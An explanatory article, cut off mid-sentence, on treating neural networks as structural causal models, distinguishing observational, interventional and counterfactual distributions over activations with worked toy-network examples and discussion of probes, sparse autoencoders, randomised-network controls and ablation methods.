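# Observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions over a neural network's activations

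## A neural network as a causal model

A causal model defines observational, interventional and counterfactual probability distributions over its variables. When the model describes a neural network, the variables are the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An observational distribution describes the activations when nobody alters the network. An interventional distribution describes them when somebody sets one or more of them to a chosen value. A counterfactual distribution describes what a particular run would have produced if one of its activations had been different. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why trained networks produce their outputs, make claims of all three kinds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often make interventional or counterfactual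 claims on observational evidence alone.

### Layers, activations and runs

A feedforward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list from it. For the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the step as

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), starting from a⁽⁰⁾ = x.

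Here x is the input and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of numbers at layer l. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ is a list of constants called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed when the network is in use.

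An activation is a value that the network computes internally in this way, either the number at a single unit (a "neuron") or the vector of all the numbers at a layer. A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output. A run is one forward pass on one input, together with every activation it produces, and the same input always produces the same activations. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use the same recursion with a more complicated function in place of the matrix and the ReLU.

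### The structural causal model

A structural causal model has four parts, and each has a counterpart in a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of how language models respond to damage, set out the correspondence in a short primer:

- Outside causes, or exogenous variables, whose values come from beyond the model. In a network these are the inputs.
- Inner variables, or endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. In a network these are the activations and the output.
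- One function for each inner variable, which computes it from its direct causes. In a network these are the operations of the layers.
- A probability distribution over the outside causes. For a network this is the input distribution, from which the inputs under study come.

The values of the outside causes determine the value of every inner variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from sampling the input. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this point for a three-step network. Once the input and the intervention are fixed, the activations are a single vector of values, and they become random only when the input or the intervention is sampled. Some networks, such as image diffusion models, use random numbers as they compute. McGrath and colleagues handle these by adding the sources of noise to the outside causes, which keeps the functions deterministic.

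The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly helps to compute. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from Y to X exactly when, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes the value that X's function returns. A connection with weight zero thus gives no arrow. Apart from such connections, a network's causal graph is its computation graph, the diagram of which operation feeds which. In a language model that reads text from left to right, the design also rules out arrows from activations at later positions in the text to those at earlier ones.

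The fourth part, the input distribution, is easy to forget because the network file does not contain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model as a network paired with an input distribution, which represents the behaviour someone wants to explain, such as arithmetic prompts, images from one domain, or factual questions on a topic. The same language model therefore gives two different causal models when paired with arithmetic prompts and with factual questions. Their functions and arrows are identical, but their probabilities may all differ.

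Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave probability out of their causal model because the networks they study are deterministic. The model consists only of variables and mechanisms, and feeding in an input counts as another intervention, on the input variables. This is enough to work out what a given run does after a given change, but not how often a result occurs. A distribution over activations also requires a distribution over inputs.

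The graph describes how the network computes, not the world that its training data came from. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their data or learn to reason causally. Suppose a network reads medical records and one of its activations tracks whether the patient smokes. An arrow from that activation to a predicted risk of cancer means that the network uses the activation to compute the prediction. It doesn't show that smoking causes cancer, because the arrow would also be there if the network had picked up a coincidence in the records.

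Causal analysis of a neural network is very different from causal analysis in medicine or economics, where the functions are unknown and researchers have to infer them from limited data. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a network's functions and every parameter in them are known, and an investigator can read all the variables at once and intervene as often as computing time allows. But there are an enormous number of parameters, and almost none of them has an obvious meaning.

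### Two small networks

The AND network has two input bits, X1 and X2, two hidden units, A and B, and an output, Y. The first layer copies the input bits, so A = X1 and B = X2 (ReLU leaves 0 and 1 unchanged). The second layer has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, so Y = ReLU(A + B − 1). Only four runs are possible, one for each input pair. The pairs (1,1) and (0,0) each have probability 0.4, while (1,0) and (0,1) each have probability 0.1, so the two bits usually agree.

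| Input (X1, X2) | Probability | A | B | A + B − 1 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outside causes are X1 and X2, the inner variables are A, B and Y, and the graph has four arrows: X1 → A, X2 → B, A → Y and B → Y. There is no arrow between A and B, and their agreement in 80 per cent of runs comes entirely from the input distribution. Changing that distribution changes the causal model, even though the network stays the same. If all four inputs instead have probability 0.25, A and B become independent and the probability that Y = 1 drops from 0.4 to 0.25, while the last four columns of the table do not change.

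The copy network, a worked example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, has one input bit X, two hidden units A = X and B = X, and an output Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. Either hidden unit alone could produce the right output.

### Seeing, forcing and asking what would have been

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, sorted causal questions into three levels in the first chapter of his book *Causality* (2000). His later note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sets them out in a table under the headings of association, intervention and counterfactuals, with seeing, doing and imagining as the matching activities. Put to the AND network, the three kinds of question look like this:

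- Seeing: among the runs in which A happens to be 1, how often is Y equal to 1?
- Forcing: if somebody sets A to 1 in every run, whatever the input, how often is Y equal to 1?
- Asking what would have been: in a run on the input (0,1), where A was 0 and Y came out 0, what would Y have been had A been 1?

Pearl writes an observational question as an ordinary conditional probability, P(y | a). He writes an interventional question as P(y | do(a)), where do(a) means that somebody set A to a. He writes a counterfactual question as P(y_a | a′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if A had been a, given that A was actually a′ and Y was y′.

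The same three questions arise for large models. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a language model's refusal of harmful requests. The observational question is whether some internal representation predicts refusal. The interventional question is whether replacing that representation with a fixed value changes how often the model refuses. The counterfactual question is what change to the representation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

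Pearl's levels form a hierarchy because answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can therefore also answer interventional and observational ones. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what customers will do if it doubles its prices, because the new price changes how they behave. Researchers can use a trial to measure a drug's effect across a population, but they cannot observe what would have happened to the same treated patients without the drug.

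*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a complete structural causal model induces all the quantities at all three levels, so these limits do not apply to it. A network with a stated input distribution is such a model, so all three distributions are well defined for it, and for the small AND network one can work them out by hand. One can still compute one distribution and report it as another, which matters because the distributions at a lower level do not in general determine those at higher levels.

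### How the framing reached network internals

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before they described their findings in causal terms. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) traces the practice to the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. The networks in that paper were small enough that researchers could examine each unit and compare what it did with how a person would solve the task. As networks grew, researchers turned to visualisations and later to probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property (a word's part of speech, for instance) from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not whether the network's output depends on that information.

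Around 2017 and 2018 several groups began to change activations as well as read them. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust the hidden states of a language model and measured the effect on its handling of subject–verb agreement. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, built an explicit causal model of a trained image classifier. They noted that a network's structure and weights already give a causal representation of it, with neurons as the variables, but they thought this representation, though correct, was nearly useless as an explanation. A person wants to know whether the head in the picture led the network to detect a pedestrian, and no single neuron stands for a head. So they trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on the activations of several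 layers, treated the compressed codes as concepts, and ran interventions to learn a causal graph from inputs through concepts to outputs.

Harradon and colleagues argued against treating a network's own units as the default variables of its causal model. Inserting two consecutive linear layers whose weight matrices are inverses of each other leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the activations between the new layers can be almost any linear mixture of the old ones. A network's input-output behaviour therefore doesn't determine which variables its causal model should have. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around this choice of variables, which remains unsettled.

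The 2018 paper uses the word "counterfactual" loosely, and this usage has persisted. The paper describes distributions under do(·) as answers to "counterfactual questions", though they are interventional on Pearl's levels. Mueller and colleagues, following the philosopher David Lewis, call interventions in general "counterfactual interventions". Readers who see the word "counterfactual" in this literature therefore have to check which of Pearl's levels the experiment belongs to.

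Causal work on language models became popular with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Mediation analysis is an older statistical method that splits the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Vig and colleagues treated the network itself as the causal graph, and its neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) as the intermediate variables. In one example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" with a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" with 3.1 per cent. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To find how much of such a shift passes through one neuron, they kept the original sentence but gave the neuron the value it takes on the altered one. They found that relatively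 few components carried much of the effect. They also noted that a network can process the same sentence under both treatments, whereas a medical patient receives only one and the outcome of the other stays unknown.

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters without proposing what it computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests hypotheses about what components compute. The investigator first writes down a simple algorithm as a causal model and matches its variables to locations in the network. They then swap activations at those locations between runs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since the network is also a causal model, this tests whether the algorithm is a faithful simplification of it. Geiger and colleagues later extended the theory to features, meaning directions or subspaces of activation space that spread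 over many neurons and can overlap, and showed that it covers many existing methods.

By the mid-2020s, treating a neural network as a causal model was common enough that debate had moved on to what this requires of researchers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which the standard analysis found responses to human social situations in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. On 300 film reviews, some components of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. The correlation analysis deliberately omitted the usual correction for testing many hypotheses at once, so it illustrates a possible error more than it measures how often researchers make it. The paper proposes treating every interpretability claim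 as a statistical inference about a stated causal question, reporting the uncertainty and using randomised networks for comparison. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations that their evidence cannot distinguish.

Both are position papers, though *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests one part of its remedy, the comparison with randomised networks, on three probing tasks. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, a trained language model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The mapping from network to causal model is a definition, so it does not depend on the results of such tests.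 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also limits its scope, exempting exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, studies of what human users understand, and any system that has no fixed input distribution.

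## What recording activations on sampled inputs gives

Sampling inputs, running the network on them and writing down its activations yields draws from the observational distribution, the joint distribution of activations and outputs when nobody alters the network. Mathematicians call it the pushforward of the input distribution. Each input carries its probability over to the activations it produces, and inputs that produce the same activations pool their probabilities. If F(u) is the full list of activations and outputs that the network computes from input u, then

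P(v) = the total probability of all inputs u for which F(u) = v.

When activations vary continuously, any single list v usually has probability zero, and the same rule gives the probability of a region of activation space instead.

### Joint, marginal and conditional probabilities

The joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of activation values. In the AND network, there are eight combinations of 0 and 1 for (A, B, Y), but only four occur: (1,1,1) and (0,0,0), with probability 0.4 each, and (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), with probability 0.1 each. These four are the distribution's support, the set of activation states that sampled inputs can produce.

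A marginal distribution describes one variable and ignores the rest. Adding up the runs in which Y is 1 gives P(Y=1) = 0.4, and doing the same for A gives P(A=1) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A conditional distribution keeps only the runs with some property and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Among the runs in which A happens to be 1,

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Marginals do not determine the joint distribution. If all four inputs have probability 0.25, A and B are still each 1 in half of the runs, so the histogram of each unit is unchanged. But P(Y=1 | A=1) drops to 0.5, because B is now 1 in only half of the runs where A is 1. A researcher who stores each unit's values without noting which ones came from the same run cannot tell these two cases apart.

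### Drawing the samples

The AND network has only four inputs, so one can list them all and get exact probabilities. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and researchers estimate the distribution by sampling:

1. Draw an input from the input distribution.
2. Run the network on it without changing anything.
3. Record the activations of interest and the output, keeping values from the same run together.
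4. Repeat with fresh inputs until there are N runs.
5. Estimate a probability by the fraction of runs in which the event occurs, and a mean by the average. For a conditional probability, use only the runs that meet the condition.

The standard error of a probability p estimated from N runs is √(p(1−p)/N). With 1,000 runs of the AND network, the estimate of P(Y=1) has a standard error of about 0.015. The estimate of P(Y=1 | A=1) uses only the 500 or so runs in which A is 1, and its standard error is about 0.018. Reducing either error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs.

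With a language model, researchers must also choose which tokens to record, because one text yields a separate activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens from the same document tend to be alike, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, recorded every position except the opening marker when they collected training data, but took a single token per document when they compared distributions. The first procedure gives long documents more weight, so the two sample slightly different distributions.

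Here the weights are fixed and only the inputs are random. Much of the mathematical theory of neural networks instead fixes the input and studies how the output varies over random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use two terms from statistical physics, calling an average over inputs for one particular network "quenched" and an average over weights "annealed". The figure P(Y=1) = 0.4 is quenched. Feeding the input (1,1) to thousands of networks with random weights would also give a distribution of Y, but it would describe the architecture and the way the weights were chosen rather than any particular network.

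### Rare states, and computing without samples

Sampling works poorly for rare events. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it is inactive on all N independent tokens is (1−p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when N is about 3/p (because ln 20 ≈ 3). For a feature active on one token in a million, a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires about three million tokens. Measuring its frequency to within about 10 per cent requires roughly 100/p tokens, or a hundred million. Correlation between neighbouring tokens raises both figures, and sampling cannot produce a state that has probability zero under the input distribution.

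Wu and colleagues point out that when a probability p is below 1/N, estimating it from N sampled inputs gives a larger mean squared error than guessing zero. The error is about p/N for the sampled estimate and p² for the guess of zero.

Their paper describes how to avoid this by estimating activation statistics from the weights, without running the network, when the input distribution is simple enough. The method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the activation distribution by its cumulants and computes them layer by layer. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they measure departures from one. The method computes the effect of a weight matrix on the cumulants exactly. It approximates the effect of the nonlinear function by expanding the function as a series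 of polynomials and dropping the later terms.

In the AND network, A + B − 1 has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.8, where 0.15 is the covariance of A and B. If it were Gaussian, the mean of its ReLU, Y, would be √(0.8/(2π)), or about 0.357. This is about a tenth too low, since the true mean is 0.4, because the sum of two on–off units is far from Gaussian. The approximation is much better in a wide network with random weights, where each unit sums many small contributions.

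Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks of width 256 with Gaussian inputs. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. The method's advantage was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error under 30 per cent.

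So far this method works only for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center, which developed it, explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that training can make particular high-order departures from the Gaussian important, and that the algorithm does not identify which ones to track. The center calls random networks the "base case" of a longer programme, and has set up a contest with AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform, to predict each neuron's mean activation from the weights of random networks. Real text poses another problem, because nobody has a formula for its distribution. So for trained language models, recordings remain the main source of information about the observational distribution.

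### What probes, sparse autoencoders and top examples estimate

A probe estimates a conditional distribution, the probability of a label given an activation vector. Its accuracy on held-out data measures how well a classifier of that kind can predict the label from the activations under one input distribution. It does not show whether the network uses that information.

A probe can decode a label solely because of how the inputs are distributed. In the AND network, a probe that reads the second input bit, X2, from hidden unit A is right 80 per cent of the time. Although X2 has no influence on A, the probe works because the two input bits agree in most runs. When all four inputs are equally likely, the same probe's accuracy falls to chance, 50 per cent.

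Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. Training minimises the average reconstruction error over recorded activations, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero latents small. An SAE therefore estimates an efficient sparse description of one layer's marginal distribution. Joshi and colleagues note that recorded activations do not establish that this description is unique.

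There are reasons to expect that it is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate the features without further assumptions. In the copy network, an extreme case, hidden units A and B are equal in every run, so a single latent pointing along both reconstructs every activation perfectly. The recordings do not show that the two units have separate connections to the output.

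A fixed dataset does not determine which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across initialisations. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some settings the decoder's directions are fairly stable across training runs, while the codes assigned to individual activations often are not. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), good reconstruction takes far fewer activations than current practice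 uses, but features reappear more reliably on retraining as the number of activations grows. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the individual features are reproducible.

Top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset on which a neuron or feature takes its largest values. A researcher looks for what they have in common and names the neuron after it. These examples come from the upper tail of the neuron's marginal distribution, so they leave out nearly all inputs. Many researchers now have a language model write the description, then check whether the description predicts activation on text the model has not seen. This check covers more of the distribution but still concerns only when the feature is active, so Joshi and colleagues class it as observational evidence too.

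### Generative models of activations

A more ambitious use of recordings is to model the whole distribution of a layer's activations and draw new ones from it. Luo and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. They took one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model running on web text. To train the diffusion model, they mixed each activation z₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions t,

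z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε,

and had it learn to predict the difference ε − z₀ from the mixture. To generate a new activation, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Unlike an SAE, it does not assume that activations are sparse sums of directions.

People can't judge a generated activation by looking at it, so the team used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of samples. Two finite sets of real activations also differ slightly, so the distance between them serves as a floor. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the floor was 0.22. Activations generated by the largest diffusion model, with 3.3 billion parameters, scored 0.53. Activations reconstructed by an SAE scored 1.99, even though reconstruction is an easier task because it starts from real activations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the corresponding distances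 were 2.60, 5.93 and 6.91.

The paper describes the generated activations as near-indistinguishable from real ones. That holds for a plot of the two directions in which the activations vary most, but in the larger model the Fréchet distance was still more than twice the floor. The Fréchet distance also depends only on means and covariances, so two distributions could match on it and still differ in their rare states. In a more demanding test, the team partly obscured real activations with noise, used the diffusion model to restore them, and put the restored versions back into the language model. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions.

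The main models describe one layer and one token at a time, so they learn a marginal distribution, not the joint distribution over the output and the activations at different positions in a text. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, again modeling single activations and using the distance between two sets of real activations as the standard of comparison. Both papers also use the fitted model to repair activations that researchers have altered, which requires a good description of natural activations.

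### Change the dataset, change the finding

All these estimates depend on the inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration, using the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's final layer. On Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. On novels, its top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have supported a different, confident label for the neuron.

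To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. Annotators then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in activation space, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

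Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each collection. Within a region, neighbouring sentences have similar meanings, so the sentences at the far end nearly always have something in common. Some concepts did behave consistently. In 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, the word's frequency steadily rose or fell as the neuron's activation rose. For the novels and the Wikipedia passages together, the figure was 7 per cent. The study covers a small sample of neurons in one old model, so its percentages may not carry over to current ones. But the explanation isn't specific to BERT and applies wherever datasets occupy separate regions.

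Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem at the training stage. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs with identical settings on one layer of a small chat model, one using the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other using a million chatbot conversations. On conversations, the chat-trained SAE explained 81 per cent of the variance in activations and the Pile-trained one 75 per cent. On the Pile, the chat-trained SAE explained 74 per cent and the Pile-trained one 81 per cent.

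The difference was much larger for one particular concept. The team computed a "refusal direction", the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, and tried to rebuild it from each SAE's latents. The Pile-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than the chat-trained SAE did with one. This is probably because harmful text is common enough in the Pile but harmful instructions to an assistant are rare, so using one of an SAE's roughly 33,000 latents for them would improve its reconstruction little. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations also rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. However, the experiment used one small model and trained one SAE per dataset. SAEs vary so much with initialisation alone that some of the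 contrast between individual latents may be luck.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that the features of an optimal SAE must meet. For example, no feature should be active only when some other feature is active. Real SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but failed more as the test data became less similar to it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether features that track if a question is answerable still do so on other kinds of question. Some transferred well and others did not, while probes on the raw activations did better than SAE features within a single domain. One attempted remedy, *FaithfulSAE* (2025), aims to train SAEs without any external dataset. Otherwise, a feature found on one dataset should be treated as a description of that dataset's activations until someone has tested it on another.

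### Comparing probes with randomised networks

Testing on several datasets does not reveal whether training had anything to do with a finding. That is the purpose of the comparison with randomised networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The researcher fits the same probe to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, each of which has its own observational distribution over the same inputs. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

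(k + 1) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies it can go no lower than 1/101, or about 0.01.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer of BERT, a linear probe classified sentences as positive or negative from the average of their activations. The trained network's advantage over the randomised copies grew in the later layers but was not significant at any layer. The part-of-speech probes used single tokens from 500 sentences, and on that task the trained network's middle layers did beat the copies.

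Random networks do well here because they preserve much of the information in their input. Even with random weights, a network gives each word its own vector, and much of that information survives the random layers. A probe can then learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. A probe's margin over random guessing therefore mixes what the network has computed with what was already in the words, and only its margin over the randomised copies can be attributed to training. For sentiment, that second margin was too small to detect with this design, but this does not show that it is zero or that BERT lacks information about sentiment.

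The geography experiment separates the two sources further. It used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, on their names. This time the 100 copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers above them were random. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates (R² ≈ 0.45). Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference reached about 25 standard deviations by the last layer.

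That last number is very large because the randomised copies scored so similarly that even a modest gain falls far outside their range. It measures the gain's reliability more than its size. The experiment supports the claim that the layers of Pythia-160m add some linearly readable geographic information, though much of what a probe finds was in the word vectors before the first layer ran.

The conclusion also depends on what one randomises. Randomising everything except the word vectors, as in the geography test, shows what the later layers add, while randomising them too shows what training as a whole adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options, including shuffled labels, partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave their annotators random directions, which worked much like a rotation and showed that the patterns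 were not evidence that individual neurons are special. Such controls matter for SAEs too, since Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on random transformers also yield features that look interpretable.

One can partly guess the labels in all three probing tasks from the words alone, which helps probes on the random copies score well. The paper suggests a contrasting task whose answer no linear probe can recover from the tokens. Probes on a randomised network should then do little better than chance, so a successful probe on the trained network would be much stronger evidence that training had built something new.

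## What forcing an activation to a value gives

Forcing an activation A to a value a means replacing the function that computes A with the constant a, leaving every other function alone, and running the network over the input distribution again. The joint distribution of activations and outputs in these altered runs is the interventional distribution, P(· | do(A=a)). Its formula is the observational one with the altered network in place of the original:

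P(v | do(A=a)) = the total probability of all inputs for which the altered network produces v.

Forcing A to a value can change the distributions of only A and the variables that the network computes from A. The inputs keep their distributions, and so do the activations that the network computes before A or alongside it.

In the AND network, do(A=1) replaces the equation A = X1 with A = 1 and keeps the other two, B = X2 and Y = ReLU(A + B − 1). Substituting 1 for A gives

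Y = ReLU(1 + B − 1) = ReLU(B) = B,

so P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = P(B=1) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The whole distribution has two states: (A, B, Y) is (1,1,1) in half of the runs and (1,0,0) in the other half. Forcing A to 0 gives Y = ReLU(B − 1), which is 0 in every run. The figure from recordings, P(Y=1 | A=1), was 0.8.

### From the equation to the code

For a large network, researchers estimate this distribution from sampled inputs, just as they do the observational one, except that they alter each run partway through:

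1. Run the network as usual until it has computed A.
2. Overwrite A with a.
3. Continue the run, so that every later operation that reads A receives a.

Overwriting A usually takes a hook, a few lines of code that execute when the run reaches a chosen point. A hook at the wrong point overwrites a different variable. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code for setting attention heads to zero. An attention layer computes its heads separately, joins their results into one list, and multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them. The faulty hook acted after the mixing, so the slice of numbers it zeroed contained contributions from every head.

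Huang measured the effect of zeroing each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task of repeating four-word sequences. Across heads, the effects measured with the faulty and correct hooks had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty experiment still estimated an interventional distribution, but it forced a variable other than a head.

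### Fixed, random and input-dependent settings

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald define interventions more generally in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). Each variable in a causal model has a rule that gives its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes, and an intervention replaces this rule with another. In do(A=a), the new rule always returns a. A new rule can also ignore the causes and draw A at random from some distribution q, or it can depend on the causes in a different way. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee uses "hard" intervention for setting a neuron to zero and "soft" intervention for replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler formula.

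A random setting gives a weighted average of the results of fixed settings:

P(y | do(A ← q)) = Σₐ q(a) P(y | do(A=a)).

If a fair coin sets A in the AND network, Y is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. A weighted average like this does not work when the new value of A depends on the input, because the result then depends on which inputs get each value as well as how often each value occurs. Suppose a researcher flips A in every run, so that A = 1 − X1. A is still 1 in half of the runs, as with the coin and in the unaltered network, but Y is 1 only on the input (0,1), which has probability 0.1.

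### The whole distribution and the average effect

Researchers seldom report the whole interventional distribution. They usually report an average effect, such as the difference between two fixed settings,

E[Y | do(A=1)] − E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5,

or the difference between one setting and the unaltered network, which for do(A=0) is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. An average can hide large differences between distributions. Forcing A to 0.5 gives Y = 0.5 when B is 1 and Y = 0 otherwise, so the mean output is 0.25. The coin gives the same mean, yet its outputs are all 0 or 1.

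The choice of output measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5 per cent, and ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. On fresh examples, zeroing one of the five most important heads lowered this log-probability by 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm) on average, compared with 0.029 for heads chosen at random.

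### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation means replacing an activation with a value meant to remove its information. Several replacement values are common, and they give different results even in the AND network. The last column below shows the average squared difference between the network's outputs with and without ablation on the same input.

| Replacement for A | Possible values of Y | Mean of Y | Mean squared change in Y |
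|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The mean of A, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| A random draw from A's marginal distribution | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A random draw from A's distribution given B | 0, 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The best constant, 0.8 | 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Zero ablation is the simplest intervention, but zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean over a reference dataset and its deviation from it on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the AND network, zeroing A removes the first input bit's effect on the output and lowers A by 0.5 on average. Mean ablation avoids that shift but produces outputs of 0.5, which the unaltered network never gives.

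Resample ablation uses the activation's value on another, randomly chosen input, so A always takes a value it could have had. That value may still clash with the other activations, since A and B now agree in only half of the runs. Drawing A from its distribution given B avoids this. When B is 1, A is still 1 with probability 0.8, so Y is still 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the joint distribution of A, B and Y is unchanged. But the output differs from the original in 16 per cent of runs, changing from 0 to 1 in half of them and from 1 to 0 in the other half. So A can influence the output even when this kind of ablation has an average effect of zero.

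The best constant in the last row comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They ask how well the network could have done without the component, and they choose the constant that keeps the altered outputs as close as possible to the original ones. For the AND network, any constant a between 0 and 1 gives Y = 0 when B is 0 and Y = a when B is 1. In the runs where B is 1, the original output was 1 with total probability 0.4 and 0 with total probability 0.1. The expected squared change is therefore

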